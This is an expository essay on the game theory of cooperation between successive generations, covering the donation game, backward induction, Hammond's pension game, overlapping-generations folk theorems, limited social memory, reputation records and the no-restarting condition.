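# Cooperation Across Generations Without Direct Reciprocity

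## Cooperation between players who come one after another

People often make sacrifices for those who come before or after them. Workers pay the pensions of retired people, and villagers leave part of a forest standing for later villagers. Economists and philosophers study this as intergenerational cooperation. The "generations" can also be successive holders of an office, owners of a business or versions of an AI system, each acting for a while before the next takes over.

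Self-interest is a poor explanation for cooperation between generations. A neighbour who receives a favour today can return it tomorrow, but a person helped by another generation may have no more choices to make, or may not exist yet, and so cannot return the help. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can be used to state this problem exactly. The usual starting point is the prisoner's dilemma.

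### The donation game

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this kind at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story that gave the prisoner's dilemma its name. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and makes each the same offer. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, they go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, they get token sentences. Each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both are worse off if they both confess than if they both stay silent.

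The donation game is a version with simpler numbers. Each player can pay a cost c to give the other a benefit b, where b is larger than c. *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks* illustrates it with two men whose blood contains a factor that the other man lacks: giving blood costs each a little and helps the other a lot. Let c = 2 and b = 5. To help is to "cooperate" and to refuse is to "defect". A player's own payoff is then:

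| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3 | −2 |
| **Player defects** | 5 | 0 |

Defecting brings 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 0 instead of −2 if the other player defects. Either way, defecting brings 2 more than cooperating, so game theorists call it the dominant choice. If both players reason this way, they end with nothing, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

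The payoffs have to include everything the players care about. Someone who valued the other player's gain more than two fifths as much as their own would willingly give up 2 so that the other could gain 5, but then the table would misstate their payoffs and they would face no dilemma. The problem is to explain how people who don't care that much about each other could still cooperate.

### What repetition adds

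When the same two players meet repeatedly, each round is followed by another with probability p, the continuation probability. Each player can then help because the other can later return the help or withhold it. This is direct reciprocity. Both might follow a trigger strategy, in which a player cooperates until the other defects and then never cooperates again.

A player who cooperates throughout gets 3 in every round that takes place. The present round is certain, the next has probability p, the one after that p², and so on. The expected total is

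3 + 3p + 3p² + … = 3 / (1 − p).

A player who defects now gets 5 at once. The partner never helps again, so later rounds bring 0 at best and the total stays at 5. Cooperation pays better when 3 / (1 − p) is greater than 5, which works out to p greater than 0.4. In letters, (b − c) / (1 − p) > b reduces to

p > c / b.

At p = 0.5 the cooperator expects 6 and the defector 5. At p = 0.3 the cooperator expects about 4.3, less than the defector's 5, and cooperation breaks down. The comparison is the same in every round, so a player who has no reason to defect now will have none later. The threshold of p = 0.4 is rather low, since at that value the game lasts fewer than two rounds on average. Pal, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2024), in *The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity*, derive the same condition for a population whose members meet in random pairs, with p as the chance that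 a given pair interacts again.

### When every player acts only once

A line of players now replaces the two lasting ones. Player 1 acts once and leaves, and after each player, another follows with probability p and does the same. A player's predecessor moves just before them, and their successor moves just after. Each player can give up 2 so that one of these neighbours gains 5.

If each player gives to the next, everyone from player 2 onwards receives 5, gives up 2 and ends with 3, as in a round of mutual cooperation. But player 2 has already received the 5 from player 1 when deciding whether to give, and can't lose it by refusing. Giving leaves player 2 with 3, and refusing leaves 5. The derivation fails here because it counted the later terms of the sum, 3p + 3p² and so on, as gains to the person who gives today, whereas they now go to later players. Raising p from 0.4 to 0.99 makes the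 line longer but doesn't change either of player 2's payoffs.

If the gifts go to predecessors, a player's payoff still includes one future term. Player 2 gives up some payoff to help player 1 and may later receive 5 from player 3. But player 1 has no move left to return the help, and player 3 got nothing from player 2. Any return must therefore be indirect reciprocity, in which a player helps one party and a different party helps that player.

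Indirect reciprocity can strongly support cooperation. In the model of Pal and colleagues, players can watch how others behave and refuse to help those who refuse. In a population of fifty whose members misread one observed act in a hundred, the threshold from their formula for b = 5 and c = 2 is about 0.014, far below 0.4. But players in that model stay in the population after they act, so others can still treat them well or badly. Someone who acts once and leaves before anybody can respond does not have this incentive to cooperate.

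### Reasoning from the last player backwards

A Nash equilibrium is a set of plans, one for each player, such that nobody would gain by changing only their own plan. In a single donation game, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. Letting the players move in turn does not by itself produce cooperation, as David Hume saw. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes his example, in which one farmer tells another, "Your corn is ripe today; mine will be so tomorrow." Both would gain by helping with each other's harvest, but the farmer who gets help today will have no reason to give any tomorrow. The other farmer foresees this and does not help, so both lose their harvests.

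Hume's farmer reasons by backward induction. He works out what the last player would do in every possible situation, treats that as fixed, and then does the same for the player before. In a line of three players, suppose player 2 can pay 2 to give 5 to player 1, and then player 3 can pay 2 to give 5 to player 2, while player 1 only receives. Player 3 promises to give if, and only if, player 2 gives. If player 2 could rely on this promise, giving would bring 5 − 2 = 3 and keeping would bring 0. But nobody comes after player 3, who would simply lose 2 by keeping the promise. Player 3 therefore keeps the money whatever player 2 has done. Player 2 works this out and keeps the money too, so player 1 gets nothing.

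In *Pay it forward*, Chuan and Zhang (2025) set up a chain of three players. The first can pass a chip to the second, who can pass one to the third, and each chip doubles in value when passed. Passing a chip always lowers the giver's own earnings, so players who care only about their own earnings never give.

A Nash equilibrium can also depend on a threat that a player would not carry out. In a variant of the example, player 3 can no longer give anything but can spend 1 unit to destroy 3 units of player 2's wealth, and threatens to do so if player 2 gives nothing to player 1. If player 2 believes the threat, they expect to lose 2 units by giving and 3 by refusing, so they give. Player 3 never has to act and loses nothing. Neither player would gain by changing their own plan, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But if player 2 did refuse, player 3 would lose a unit by carrying out the threat and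 gain nothing. A subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out such threats, because no player in it gains by departing from the plan after any history, including histories that the plan itself would never produce. The trigger strategy in the two-player repeated game meets this requirement. After a defection, each player expects the other never to help again, so helping would only lose them 2 units a round.

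Backward induction works equally well on a line of a hundred players or a million, so long as everyone knows who is last. Knowing an upper limit on the number of players is also enough, by an argument that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Kavka. Any player who reached the limit would defect, the player before would know this and defect too, and so on back to the first player. A constant continuation probability blocks the argument because there is then no limit to reason back from. When gifts go back, however, the argument applies again if everyone knows that p will be below 0.4 for some future player. That player expects at most 5p, which is less than 2, and keeps the money. The player before then expects nothing in return and keeps the money too, and cooperation unravels back to the present.

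Researchers disagree about how seriously to take this unravelling. People who play long repeated dilemmas of known length mostly behave as if they did not know when the game would end, except in the last few rounds. Theorists have also shown that small doubts about the other player's selfishness can make cooperation rational for most of such a game. In the three-player line, for example, player 2 does not need to be certain that player 3 is honest. If the chance that player 3 will keep the promise is q, giving brings player 2 an average of 5q − 2, which is positive when q is above 0.4. The unravelling depends on each player being nearly sure that later players are selfish, and sure that they expect the same of those who follow them.

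The proof that everyone must defect fails when the line of players is open-ended, but this doesn't guarantee that anyone will cooperate. The folk theorem for the two-player repeated game shows that a wide range of outcomes can be equilibria when play goes on long enough, including permanent defection. In a line of single-move players, "nobody ever gives" is also an equilibrium for every value of p, because a lone giver loses 2 and gets nothing back.

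### Which way the benefit goes, and who is still there

Real cases differ in the direction of giving and in whether giver and recipient are ever alive together. Giving back means making a sacrifice to benefit an earlier player, and giving forward means making one to benefit a later player. *Forward and Backward Intergenerational Goods* (Rangel, 2003) draws this distinction for public spending, treating social security as giving back, and spending on education and the environment as giving forward. When generations overlap, each player is alive for part of the next player's life.

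Workers who pay for pensions can be repaid by younger people whose lives overlap with theirs. A retired person can do little more for the worker who pays, but today's children will be earning when that worker is old, and they can take account of what the worker did. Economists model this as the "pension game", in which people have income only when young and cannot save.

Conservation can be a way of giving forward between people whose lives overlap. An old fisherman who leaves fish in the sea gives up some of his catch for younger fishermen he knows. But they will get the fish however they treat him, which makes giving forward harder to sustain. Rangel points out that if each generation decides only how much to invest in later ones, selfish generations invest nothing, because they benefit from earlier investments and cannot benefit from later ones. A contract would solve the problem, but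 the unborn cannot sign one and the law does not hold small children to one. Cooperation is still possible when generations overlap, because the young and the old have other dealings with each other.

When a son carries out his dead mother's will and gives her house to a charity he dislikes, he gives back to someone who can never repay him. Whether she gains anything is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* notes that later people cannot affect the well-being of earlier people if well-being has a subjective component, but might still set back interests that earlier people had in what happens after their deaths. On the subjective view, the benefit b is zero and the son is not playing a donation game with his mother. If interests outlast death, b may be large.

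Leaving groundwater for people who will live two centuries from now is an example of giving forward when the lives of giver and recipient don't overlap. The living can ruin the prospects of these future people, who can do nothing to the living in return. The water will also reach them only if no generation in between pumps it out. Finally, present choices partly determine who will be born and how many, whereas the donation game assumes that the recipient exists.

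In all four cases the recipient's gratitude is worth little or nothing to the giver, so the condition p > c/b, which depends on the recipient's next move, cannot explain why anyone gives. What could make each player in the line cooperate, if the player who benefits will not be the one who responds? And what could make it rational to reward someone for past help when that person can never do anything in return?

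## How each generation can pay the one before it

In the pension game, today's workers support the retired, and the next generation of workers can support them in turn. The game builds on the model of overlapping generations, which Samuelson (1958) introduced in *An exact consumption-loan model of interest*. Shell recalls in *Overlapping Generations* that he later gave the model this name to stress its demographic structure. Hammond (1975) studied the game in *Charity* and asked in his subtitle whether apparent altruism might be "cooperative egoism".

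### The pension game

In Hammond's game the players stand in an endless line, and each chooses once, either to pay their predecessor or to withhold. The first player has no predecessor and makes no choice. Everyone else's payoff depends on their own choice and on their successor's. Offerman, Potters and Verbon (1998), in *Cooperation in An Overlapping Generations Experiment*, used these amounts, in Dutch guilders:

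| | The successor pays | The successor withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **Player pays** | 50 | 15 |
| **Player withholds** | 70 | 30 |

Paying costs a player 20 guilders if the successor pays and 15 if the successor withholds. So if the successor's choice doesn't depend on the player's own, withholding is better, just as defecting is in the donation game. When everyone reasons this way, each player ends with 30 guilders instead of the 50 they would have had if all had paid.

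However, the successor moves later and can see what the player did. Hammond showed that players can sustain an efficient pension scheme if they use trigger strategies. In the simplest one, a player pays if every earlier player with a choice has paid, and otherwise withholds. Suppose everyone up to player 5 has paid and it is player 6's turn. If player 6 pays, player 7 will see that everyone has paid and will pay too, so player 6 gets 50. If player 6 withholds, player 7 will also withhold, and player 6 gets 30. Player 6 therefore pays player 5 without caring about player 5 or having done anything for player 7.

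This works only if player 7 would withhold after a default. Suppose player 6 is the first to default. Player 8 will then withhold no matter what player 7 does, so player 7 would get 15 by paying and 30 by withholding. The threat is credible because carrying it out saves player 7 money, whereas a player who had to spend something to destroy a defector's wealth would prefer not to punish. Every later player faces the same choice as player 7, so the trigger strategies are a subgame-perfect equilibrium, provided that each player knows what all the earlier ones did.

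Such a scheme is an unspoken contract. Nobody agreed to it and no outsider enforces it, but each player keeps to it because of how later players will respond. That response has to depend on whether the player paid. If player 6 knew that player 7 would pay in any case, player 6 could withhold payment and still collect 70.

The simple trigger strategy is severe. After a single default, nobody ever receives a pension again, and every later player gets only 30 because of something a stranger did, perhaps long ago. All of them would gain if they could agree to ignore the default and start afresh, which is a second problem with the strategy.

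### Which defaults to punish

Tit-for-tat is a milder rule. Each player looks only at their predecessor, paying if the predecessor paid and withholding otherwise. If everyone else follows it, a player gets 50 by paying and 30 by withholding. Nobody gains by changing only their own plan, so tit-for-tat is a Nash equilibrium.

Suppose that player 5 has withheld from a predecessor who had paid. Under tit-for-tat, player 6 should punish player 5 by withholding. But player 7 will see that player 6 did not pay and will also withhold, leaving player 6 with 30. If player 6 pays instead, player 7 will also pay and player 6 will get 50, so player 6 prefers to pay. Player 5 can foresee this, withhold, and get 70. Offerman and colleagues point out that tit-for-tat is not subgame perfect, because it relies on a punishment that the punisher would rather not carry out.

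Under tit-for-tat, a player who punishes a defector looks exactly like a defector. A rule known as "defector-detector" distinguishes the two by excusing players who withhold payment from a defector. In Offerman and colleagues' version, a player pays unless an odd number of the players immediately before them have withheld in a row.

If player 5 defects without excuse, player 6 sees one default and withholds. Player 7 sees two in a row, treats the second as punishment for the first, and pays player 6. Player 5 ends with 30 and player 6 with 70, and everyone from player 7 onwards gets 50 again. Player 6 prefers to withhold because paying player 5 would bring only 50. Player 7 can't gain by withholding too, because player 8 would then see three defaults in a row and withhold, leaving player 7 with 30 instead of 50. Since these comparisons cover every history a player could meet, the rule is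 subgame perfect. It punishes only the player at fault, although player 4, who paid and got nothing from player 5, still ends with only 15. Each player must know how long the current run of defaults is, not just what the last player did.

### The chance that nobody follows

So far each player has been certain to have a successor. In the donation game, where a player pays c to give the predecessor b, let another player follow with probability p. Under a trigger strategy, a player who pays gives up c and receives b if a successor arrives. A player who withholds gives up nothing and receives nothing. Paying is better when

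p × b > c.

With b = 5 and c = 2, paying is worth 2.5 − 2 = 0.5 at p = 0.5, and 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 at p = 0.3. The threshold is 0.4, exactly as for two players who keep meeting. This may look surprising, because a player who stays can hope for many more rounds and a player in the line can hope for only one payment. But the advantage of lasting cooperation over immediate defection, which was (b − c) / (1 − p) minus b, can be rewritten as

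(p × b − c) / (1 − p).

In each round, a lasting player gives up c now for a chance p of receiving b in the next round. A player in the line makes this exchange only once, and the return comes from someone else.

The condition depends on what the last player receives. Offerman and colleagues added each further player with a probability of 90% and gave the last one 40 guilders regardless of that player's choice. Under the trigger strategy, a participant could then expect 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 40 = 49 guilders from paying and 31 from withholding, and paying would have been better at any continuation probability above zero. If a real pension scheme closes, its last contributors have no such protection and will never draw the pension they paid for.

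When everyone knows who the last player is, backward induction rules out paying, as it did in the line of three. In a line of twenty, player 20 would lose 2 by paying and so withholds, and every earlier player does the same. If everyone had paid, players 2 through 19 would each have been 3 better off.

Cooperation can fail in an endless line of generations and is sometimes possible in a finite one. *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1998) gives an example in which the same two players meet in every round, and the probability of another round starts close to 1 and declines towards one half. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets x and the other loses 3. The players can cooperate if x = 4 but never do if x = 5, even though the game has no last round. Once the probability of another round is near one half, continued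 cooperation is worth about 2 / (1 − 0.5) = 4, so a player would rather defect and get 5. By backward induction, both players then defect in every earlier round too.

Benoît and Krishna argue that the important question is whether something can still reward or punish the players at the end of the game. They suggest that the gold watch some companies give at retirement may do this, although it is worth very little next to a lifetime's wages. The same could work in the line of twenty if an outsider gave player 20 a prize worth 3 for treating player 19 as the trigger strategy requires. If the record is unbroken, player 20 gains 1 by paying and collecting the prize. If it is broken, player 20 collects the prize by withholding. This gives player 19 and everyone before a reason to pay. A prize for simply paying would not work, because player 20 would then pay even after a default, and player 19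 and everyone before could safely withhold.

### Groups with members of several ages

People in a firm or a village usually make many decisions before they leave, alongside older and younger members. Cremer (1986), in *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations*, showed that an organisation with no end date can get more cooperation from its members than a single encounter would, even though each member eventually leaves. Dickson and Shepsle, in *Working and Shirking*, restate and extend this result.

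A small case of their model has three members at any time, one young, one middle-aged and one old. Each period, the old member leaves, the others move up an age, and a new young member joins. Each member can work or shirk. Working lowers the worker's payoff by 1.5 and raises each member's payoff by 1, including the worker's. The worker therefore has a net loss of 0.5, while the group has a net gain of 1.5.

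Suppose the custom is that members work when young and middle-aged and rest when old, and that everyone stops working permanently after any breach. Two people work in each period, so every member gets a benefit of 2. A worker is left with 0.5, and the old member keeps the full 2. A middle-aged member who follows the custom gets 0.5 now and 2 in old age, for a total of 2.5. One who shirks gets 1 now, from the young member's work, and nothing afterwards. A young member has even more reason to comply, since following the custom brings a total of 3 and shirking brings 1.

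The old member has no incentive to work, because resting gives them 2, working gives them only 1.5, and nothing that happens later will matter to them. If people worked at all three ages, each would gain 4.5 over a lifetime, compared with 3 under the custom. But the old member's idleness doesn't end cooperation among the others, as a known last round does when the same two people play throughout. The middle-aged member still has a reason to work, because they would otherwise lose the comfortable old age that younger members will provide.

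The custom also explains why juniors might get the hardest work. A young member who shirks loses the 2.5 they would have received in later periods, a middle-aged member loses 2, and an old member loses nothing, so the group can ask the largest sacrifice of the young. Cremer found that it can be best to give the youngest workers the most arduous tasks. In the small example, if the burden of work rises from 1.5 to 2.6, the custom of working for two periods collapses, because a young member would get 0.8 from following it and 1 from shirking. A custom that requires only the young to work survives, because they lose 1.6 at first but then receive 1 in each of two later periods.

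At any given moment, such a custom has the young working for the old, so Dickson and Shepsle use Rangel's term and classify it as giving back. Their examples are tribes in which young men fight while elders enjoy the privileges, and political parties in which junior legislators do most of the routine work. These examples fit the model but don't test it, since a tribe might send its young men to fight simply because they are stronger.

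### Rewarding those who punish

Salant (1991), in *A repeated game with finitely lived overlapping generations of players*, and Smith (1992), in *Folk theorems in overlapping generations games*, extended the theory beyond these particular games. The best-known general result is a folk theorem by Kandori (1992), in *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players*, for groups whose members come and go. If the members live long enough and overlap for long enough, they can sustain approximately any outcome that benefits them all.

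The main obstacle to such a theorem is that punishing someone may burden the punishers. In the pension game a punisher saves money, but if a villager overgrazes the common pasture, the others may have to spend their days guarding it, and each would prefer to leave this to the rest. *A New Folk Theorem in OLG Games* (Morooka, 2022) explains that with three or more players, the punishers must be better off afterwards than the person they punish, or they will not punish.

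In an ordinary repeated game, the defector is still present when the punishers are rewarded. If the villagers all want the same thing, say a better well, then rewarding the punishers also rewards the defector, which weakens the punishment. Theorists usually avoid this problem by assuming that some players' payoffs can be raised without raising others'. Kandori doesn't need this assumption, because in his construction the punishers get their reward after the defector has gone.

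Suppose the overgrazing villager will leave the village in five years, and guarding the pasture until then makes each of the others worse off by 3 a year, or 15 in all. Once the overgrazer has left and can't share the benefit, the village adopts an arrangement that gives each guard 1 a year more than they would have had if they had neglected their duty. A guard who stays another twenty years gains 20, which is more than the 15 they lost. The method depends on people living long and leaving at different times. If the guards left with the overgrazer, nobody could reward them.

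Defections late in life need separate treatment, since someone about to leave has little time to suffer a punishment. In proving a theorem similar to those of Kandori and Smith, Benoît and Krishna reserve the last part of each player's life for the outcome that player likes best. The player has nothing to gain by defecting during that period, and would lose that outcome by defecting earlier. Morooka's proof includes a similar bonus before retirement. If a young member defects just as the oldest is about to leave, the main punishment in Morooka's proof begins only after a newcomer has replaced the oldest.

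These rewards and punishments can last many years, but if lives are long enough, they hardly affect anyone's lifetime average. Because they still have a small effect, the outcome can only approximate the intended one. The theorems also depend on long lives, so they hardly apply to groups with quick turnover, such as a committee whose members serve two short terms.

How much people discount the future also matters. *Characterizing the Feasible Payoff Set of OLG Repeated Games* (Kim and Morooka, 2024) reports that Kandori assumed players value all periods of their lives equally, and that he noted a similar result holds if they discount the future only slightly. Morooka's theorem instead fixes the discount rate and then makes lives longer. A young person and an old one then value a benefit twenty years away differently, which lets them trade. Each member can be treated very well when young,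 at the others' expense, and later help treat newcomers the same way, at an age they cared little about when they joined. The young do best under this arrangement, unlike in Cremer's, where they work hardest.

### The equilibrium in which nobody pays

None of these theorems shows that people will cooperate. "Everyone always withholds" is also a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the pension game, since a lone payer gets 15 instead of 30. Dickson and Shepsle find the same in their model, where they name the outcome in which nobody ever works after Thomas Hobbes. The simple trigger strategy depends on this bad equilibrium. Player 7's threat to withhold is credible because withholding is player 7's best choice once everyone expects it.

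Hammond thought the players would see that the cooperative equilibrium was in their own interest, and that one could reasonably expect them to settle on it. Offerman and colleagues treat this as a question for experiment, and in their first test most participants withheld payment.

Hammond's argument is strongest when there are only two candidate equilibria and one is better for everybody, but there are usually many more. Binmore (2007) notes in *The Origins of Fair Play* that repeated games have very many equilibria, and that many of these are efficient, meaning that nobody can gain without someone else losing. He thinks that human ideas of fairness evolved to settle such choices, much as a country settles on which side of the road to drive on. If so, part of the reason a particular society pays its pensions is its history, which these models leave out.

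Members of different ages may also disagree about which equilibrium is best. Suppose work costs 2.4 in the three-member group. Both customs are then stable, whether only the young work or the middle-aged work too. The young member expects 1.2 from the longer working life and 0.6 from the shorter. The old member, who only receives, gets 2 from the longer and 1 from the shorter. The middle-aged member expects 1.6 from the longer and 2 from the shorter, having already done the work that both customs require. In a vote, the young and old members would choose the longer working life over the middle-aged member's objection.

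Even with only two equilibria, a player has to guess what the next player will do. Suppose player 6 believes that player 7 will follow the trigger strategy with probability q and will otherwise withhold whatever happens. Paying brings an average of 50q + 15(1 − q), or 15 + 35q, and withholding brings 30, so paying is better if q is above 3/7, about 43%. Player 7 will make a similar calculation about player 8, and player 8 about player 9, so each player has a reason to pay only if they are confident enough that later players will pay too.

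Talking may not remove the doubt. Binmore discusses two hunters who do best by hunting a stag together but can each catch a hare alone. Each wants the other to hunt the stag, whatever they plan to do themselves, so a promise to cooperate is no evidence that they will. In the pension game, player 6 can show good faith by paying. But player 7 needs to know whether player 8 will pay, and player 8 may not be there yet to ask.

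## What later generations must know, and why they must not start afresh

The unspoken contracts described so far require players to know a good deal about the past. Kandori and Smith assumed in their folk theorems that players know everything that has happened, but few contributors to a pension scheme know what workers did eighty years ago.

Even with better knowledge, each later generation might still prefer to be in the position of the first people to draw a pension, who had paid for nobody else's.

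### When players see only part of the past

*Informational Constraints and the Overlapping Generations Model* (Bhaskar, 1998) showed that even mild limits on what players know can rule out transfers from young to old. To follow the argument in the pension game, suppose each player sees only what the last two players did. Player 7 then sees the choices of players 5 and 6, and player 8 will see those of players 6 and 7.

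Player 7's payoff depends on their own choice and on player 8's. Player 8 can't see what player 5 did and so can't respond to it. Player 7 therefore faces the same comparison whatever player 5 did. The four possible payoffs all differ, so one choice is strictly better, and player 7 makes it. Every other player is in the same position, so nobody responds to anyone further back than their immediate predecessor.

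This makes player 8 respond only to player 7. Player 6's action can no longer affect player 8's choice, so player 7 has no reason to respond to it either. Nobody then responds to what earlier players did, so a player who withholds loses nothing later, and everyone withholds.

If players could see back a hundred places, the argument would need a hundred steps but reach the same conclusion. Tit-for-tat, with a memory of one place, failed for this reason. The trigger strategy avoids this problem because each player knows the whole past, so the next player can see every event that the previous one could.

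The argument assumes that players never leave their choices to chance. A rule that sometimes does can restore the transfers. Under one such rule, each player pays if their predecessor paid, and tosses a coin if their predecessor withheld. A player who pays gets 50 guilders. A player who withholds gets 70 or 30 with equal chances, which also averages 50, so no player has a reason to depart from the rule. Once people are paying, they continue to pay. Game theorists call such rules mixed strategies, and Bhaskar found that they can sustain transfers even when players have little information.

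But the coin toss depends on an exact tie. Real people have slight private feelings about paying, worth perhaps a few cents either way. These break the tie, so a player who slightly enjoys paying will pay and one who slightly dislikes it will withhold, whatever their predecessor did. To an outsider the choice may still look like a coin toss. Since successors no longer respond to what a player did, withholding has no bad consequences and saves 15 or 20 guilders, far more than anyone's feelings are worth. Bhaskar showed that only the outcome without transfers survives such disturbances.

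This is a serious failing in a mixed strategy, because small private differences are the usual justification for using one. John Harsanyi argued in 1973 that people can appear to choose at random when small considerations that others can't see decide their choices, but his defence does not apply to the coin-tossing pension scheme.

### How far the result extends

Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2013), in *A Foundation for Markov Equilibria in Sequential Games with Finite Social Memory*, extended the argument to a large class of games in which players move one at a time. In these games every player, except possibly one, has a limited life and cannot observe events beyond some point in the past. Only Markov equilibria then survive small private disturbances. In a Markov equilibrium, players respond to the past only so far as it affects what they can do or gain now. They can respond to a depleted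 fishery, because it changes the next catch, but not to a predecessor's default in the pension game, which has no such effect.

The exception for one player covers cases like a shop that lasts forever and faces a series of rivals, each of whom sees only what happened in the previous period. The shop wants to deter them by fighting anyone who enters. Suppose a rival enters only if the shop gave way last time. A patient enough shop then gains by fighting every entrant, whatever it did before. But a rival who expects a fight in any case should stay out even after the shop has given way. Giving way would then not draw in the next rival, so the shop would have no reason to fight. The shop's memory of earlier periods doesn't solve this, because its rivals can't see that far back.

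*An Anti-folk Theorem in Overlapping Generations Games with Limited Observability* (Yoon, 2001) reaches a similar conclusion for certain classes of games in which newcomers see only recent history. Bhaskar and colleagues report that when players can vary the size of their payments, efficient transfers are possible without randomizing, but that small disturbances eliminate these transfers.

The result does not hold when several people act at the same time. Two villagers who can only lift a beam together may both stay at home because of an old quarrel. Each is right to stay at home if the other does, even if nobody will remember the quarrel next year. An old event cannot matter in this way in a line of single players, because nobody else is acting at the same time.

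Knowing less can also sometimes help players cooperate. In an example from Bhaskar and colleagues, each player can give up 1 so that their predecessor gains 2. Each player sees only how many of the last two players paid, and the rule is to pay if both did and otherwise withhold. If player 6 defaults after a long run of payments, player 7 sees that only one of the last two players paid and withholds, and payments end.

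If player 7 had known that player 5 defaulted and player 6 paid, paying would have been better, because player 8 would then have seen two payments and paid in turn. Players who knew both choices would therefore not carry out the punishment, and the scheme would fail. The total alone doesn't show who defaulted. Player 6 is the likelier defaulter, because if it were player 5, two players would have to have broken the rule. Player 7 then strictly prefers to withhold payment, and small disturbances don't change that.

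### Money and messages

In an earlier version of his work, *Sustaining Inter-Generational Altruism When Social Memory Is Bounded* (1994), Bhaskar suggested that money might make up for a short social memory. In the donation game, player 1 could start with a token that nobody can copy, and each player would give to their predecessor only in exchange for it. Player 7 would give up 2 for the token and receive 5 when player 8 takes it over. If player 7 refused to give, they would have nothing to offer player 8. Player 8 doesn't need to know any history, because anyone after player 1 who holds the token must have paid for it.

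The token is worth having only if the next player will accept it, so the fear that nobody will pay becomes a fear that nobody will take the token. The arrangement is also fragile when each generation has only one player, because one refusal leaves the token with someone who is about to depart. Having many buyers in each generation avoids this weakness.

Older players could instead tell younger ones what happened, but they may have a reason to lie. Under the defector-detector rule, a player 7 who cheated an honest player 6 would want player 8 to believe that player 6 had defaulted. Bhaskar and colleagues similarly conjecture that when business owners sell their firms at retirement, and a firm's history affects its price, they will report whichever history fetches the highest price, so buyers will learn nothing from the report. Bhaskar and colleagues also note that if nobody passes on any information,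 no single player gains by starting to.

Parents who care about their children have less reason to mislead them. *A “Super” Folk Theorem for Dynastic Repeated Games* (Anderlini, Gerardi and Lagunoff, 2006) studies families whose members each live for one period and know the past only from their parent's private message. Each person cares about the payoffs of all their descendants, but less about those of more distant ones. With these messages, the families can sustain any outcome that they could sustain by observing the whole past.

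The messages also make bad outcomes possible. If people care enough about their descendants, some equilibria leave families worse off than they could have guaranteed themselves in a single round of the game. This can happen in a prisoner's dilemma with three or more players. Someone who cares mostly about descendants controls little of what matters to them, because later players decide the rest. In these equilibria, a parent sometimes can't tell a child something about the past that affects what the child should do, and members of the same generation hold conflicting beliefs. The model also assumes that players care about their own successors, which players in the pension game don't.

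### Personal records

A simple record of each person's conduct is easier to keep than a history of the whole society. *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2019) models a population whose members meet in random pairs. Each person's record counts only their own defections. Two people cooperate when both have fewer than a set number of defections, and otherwise both defect.

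This can work if defecting saves more when the partner also defects, as when fighting off a predator alone is much more dangerous than fighting it off with help. In one of Clark and colleagues' examples, about 71% of the population can cooperate when lives are long and errors rare. But in the donation game, giving lowers the giver's payoff by 2 whatever the partner does. If a player's own future makes it worthwhile to give to someone with a good record, giving to someone with a bad record is equally worthwhile. Nobody then has a positive reason to turn away defectors, and Clark and colleagues conclude that records of this kind can't robustly support cooperation.

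*Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (2024) uses the same test of small disturbances and finds a related limit when people can erase entries from their own records. When records describe only a person's own conduct, a player can treat two partners differently only if the player expects them to behave differently now. A bad record that doesn't help predict its owner's next move therefore brings no punishment.

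Records can pass this test if some people are honest. *Intergroup cooperation and reputation for honesty in an OLG framework* (Li and Lukyanov, 2025), a working paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, describes people who each play a prisoner's dilemma twice, once when young against an old partner and once when old against a young one. Honest people cooperate unless their partner has a stigma, which a person acquires by defecting against someone who cooperated. The others are strategic, and always defect when old because they won't play again, but may cooperate when young to reach old age with a clear record. A stigma is informative because only strategic people acquire one, and they will defect when old.

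Li and Lukyanov found that some forgiveness, which gives offenders a fresh start, does not help cooperation. Suppose mutual cooperation earns each player 1, mutual defection earns 0, and defecting against a cooperator earns 1.5. Suppose also that 40% of people are honest, and that the loss from cooperating with a defector is spread evenly across people between 0 and 1.

The formulas in the revised version, *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game* (2025), imply that about 41% of strategic young people cooperate with a partner whose record is clear. If the authorities erase one stigma in ten before old age, the share falls to about 17%, and if they erase one in six, no strategic person cooperates.

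The revision also corrects the first version's failure to treat a clear record as evidence of honesty, which it is because honest people always keep their records clear and some strategic people don't. The revision keeps the conclusion about forgiveness but states it more carefully. When the gain from defecting is large, two outcomes can be stable, one in which all strategic young people cooperate with someone who has a clear record and one in which none do. Erasing records then means that people need more confidence in one another to reach the better outcome.

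This model contains no mistakes, so nobody acquires a stigma by accident and forgiveness has little chance to do good. In Clark and colleagues' model, by contrast, even people who always try to cooperate are sometimes recorded as defecting, and cooperation would break down if the rule did not tolerate a few bad marks. A society whose records contain errors can therefore have good reason to overlook some bad marks, even though this weakens the incentive to behave well.

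### The advantage of going first

Even players who know the whole past may want to start afresh. In the donation game with b = 5 and c = 2, suppose everyone is sure of having a successor and every player after the first gives to their predecessor. Player 1 receives 5 and gives nothing. Everyone else receives 5, gives up 2 and ends with 3. Player 7 may therefore prefer to give nothing, declare the old contract over, and propose a new one in which player 8 makes the first gift. If player 8 agrees, player 7 gets 5 instead of 3.

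Under the trigger strategy, player 8 should refuse. But if the refusal ends all giving, player 8 gets nothing, whereas accepting the new contract would bring 3 if player 9 honours it. Players 7 and 8 would therefore both like to set aside the threat that kept player 7 cooperating. Player 8 would like a third contract, beginning with player 8, even better, since it might bring 5. Player 9 can reason the same way, and if everyone acts on that reasoning, nobody gives.

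Prescott and Ríos-Rull (2000), in *On the Equilibrium Concept for Overlapping Generations Organizations*, turned this objection into a requirement. They imagine that the young can always leave the old behind, move to another island, and start a new society in which they will be the first old generation. A scheme can last only if no generation would gain by doing so. This "no restarting" condition means that every generation must do at least as well as the first.

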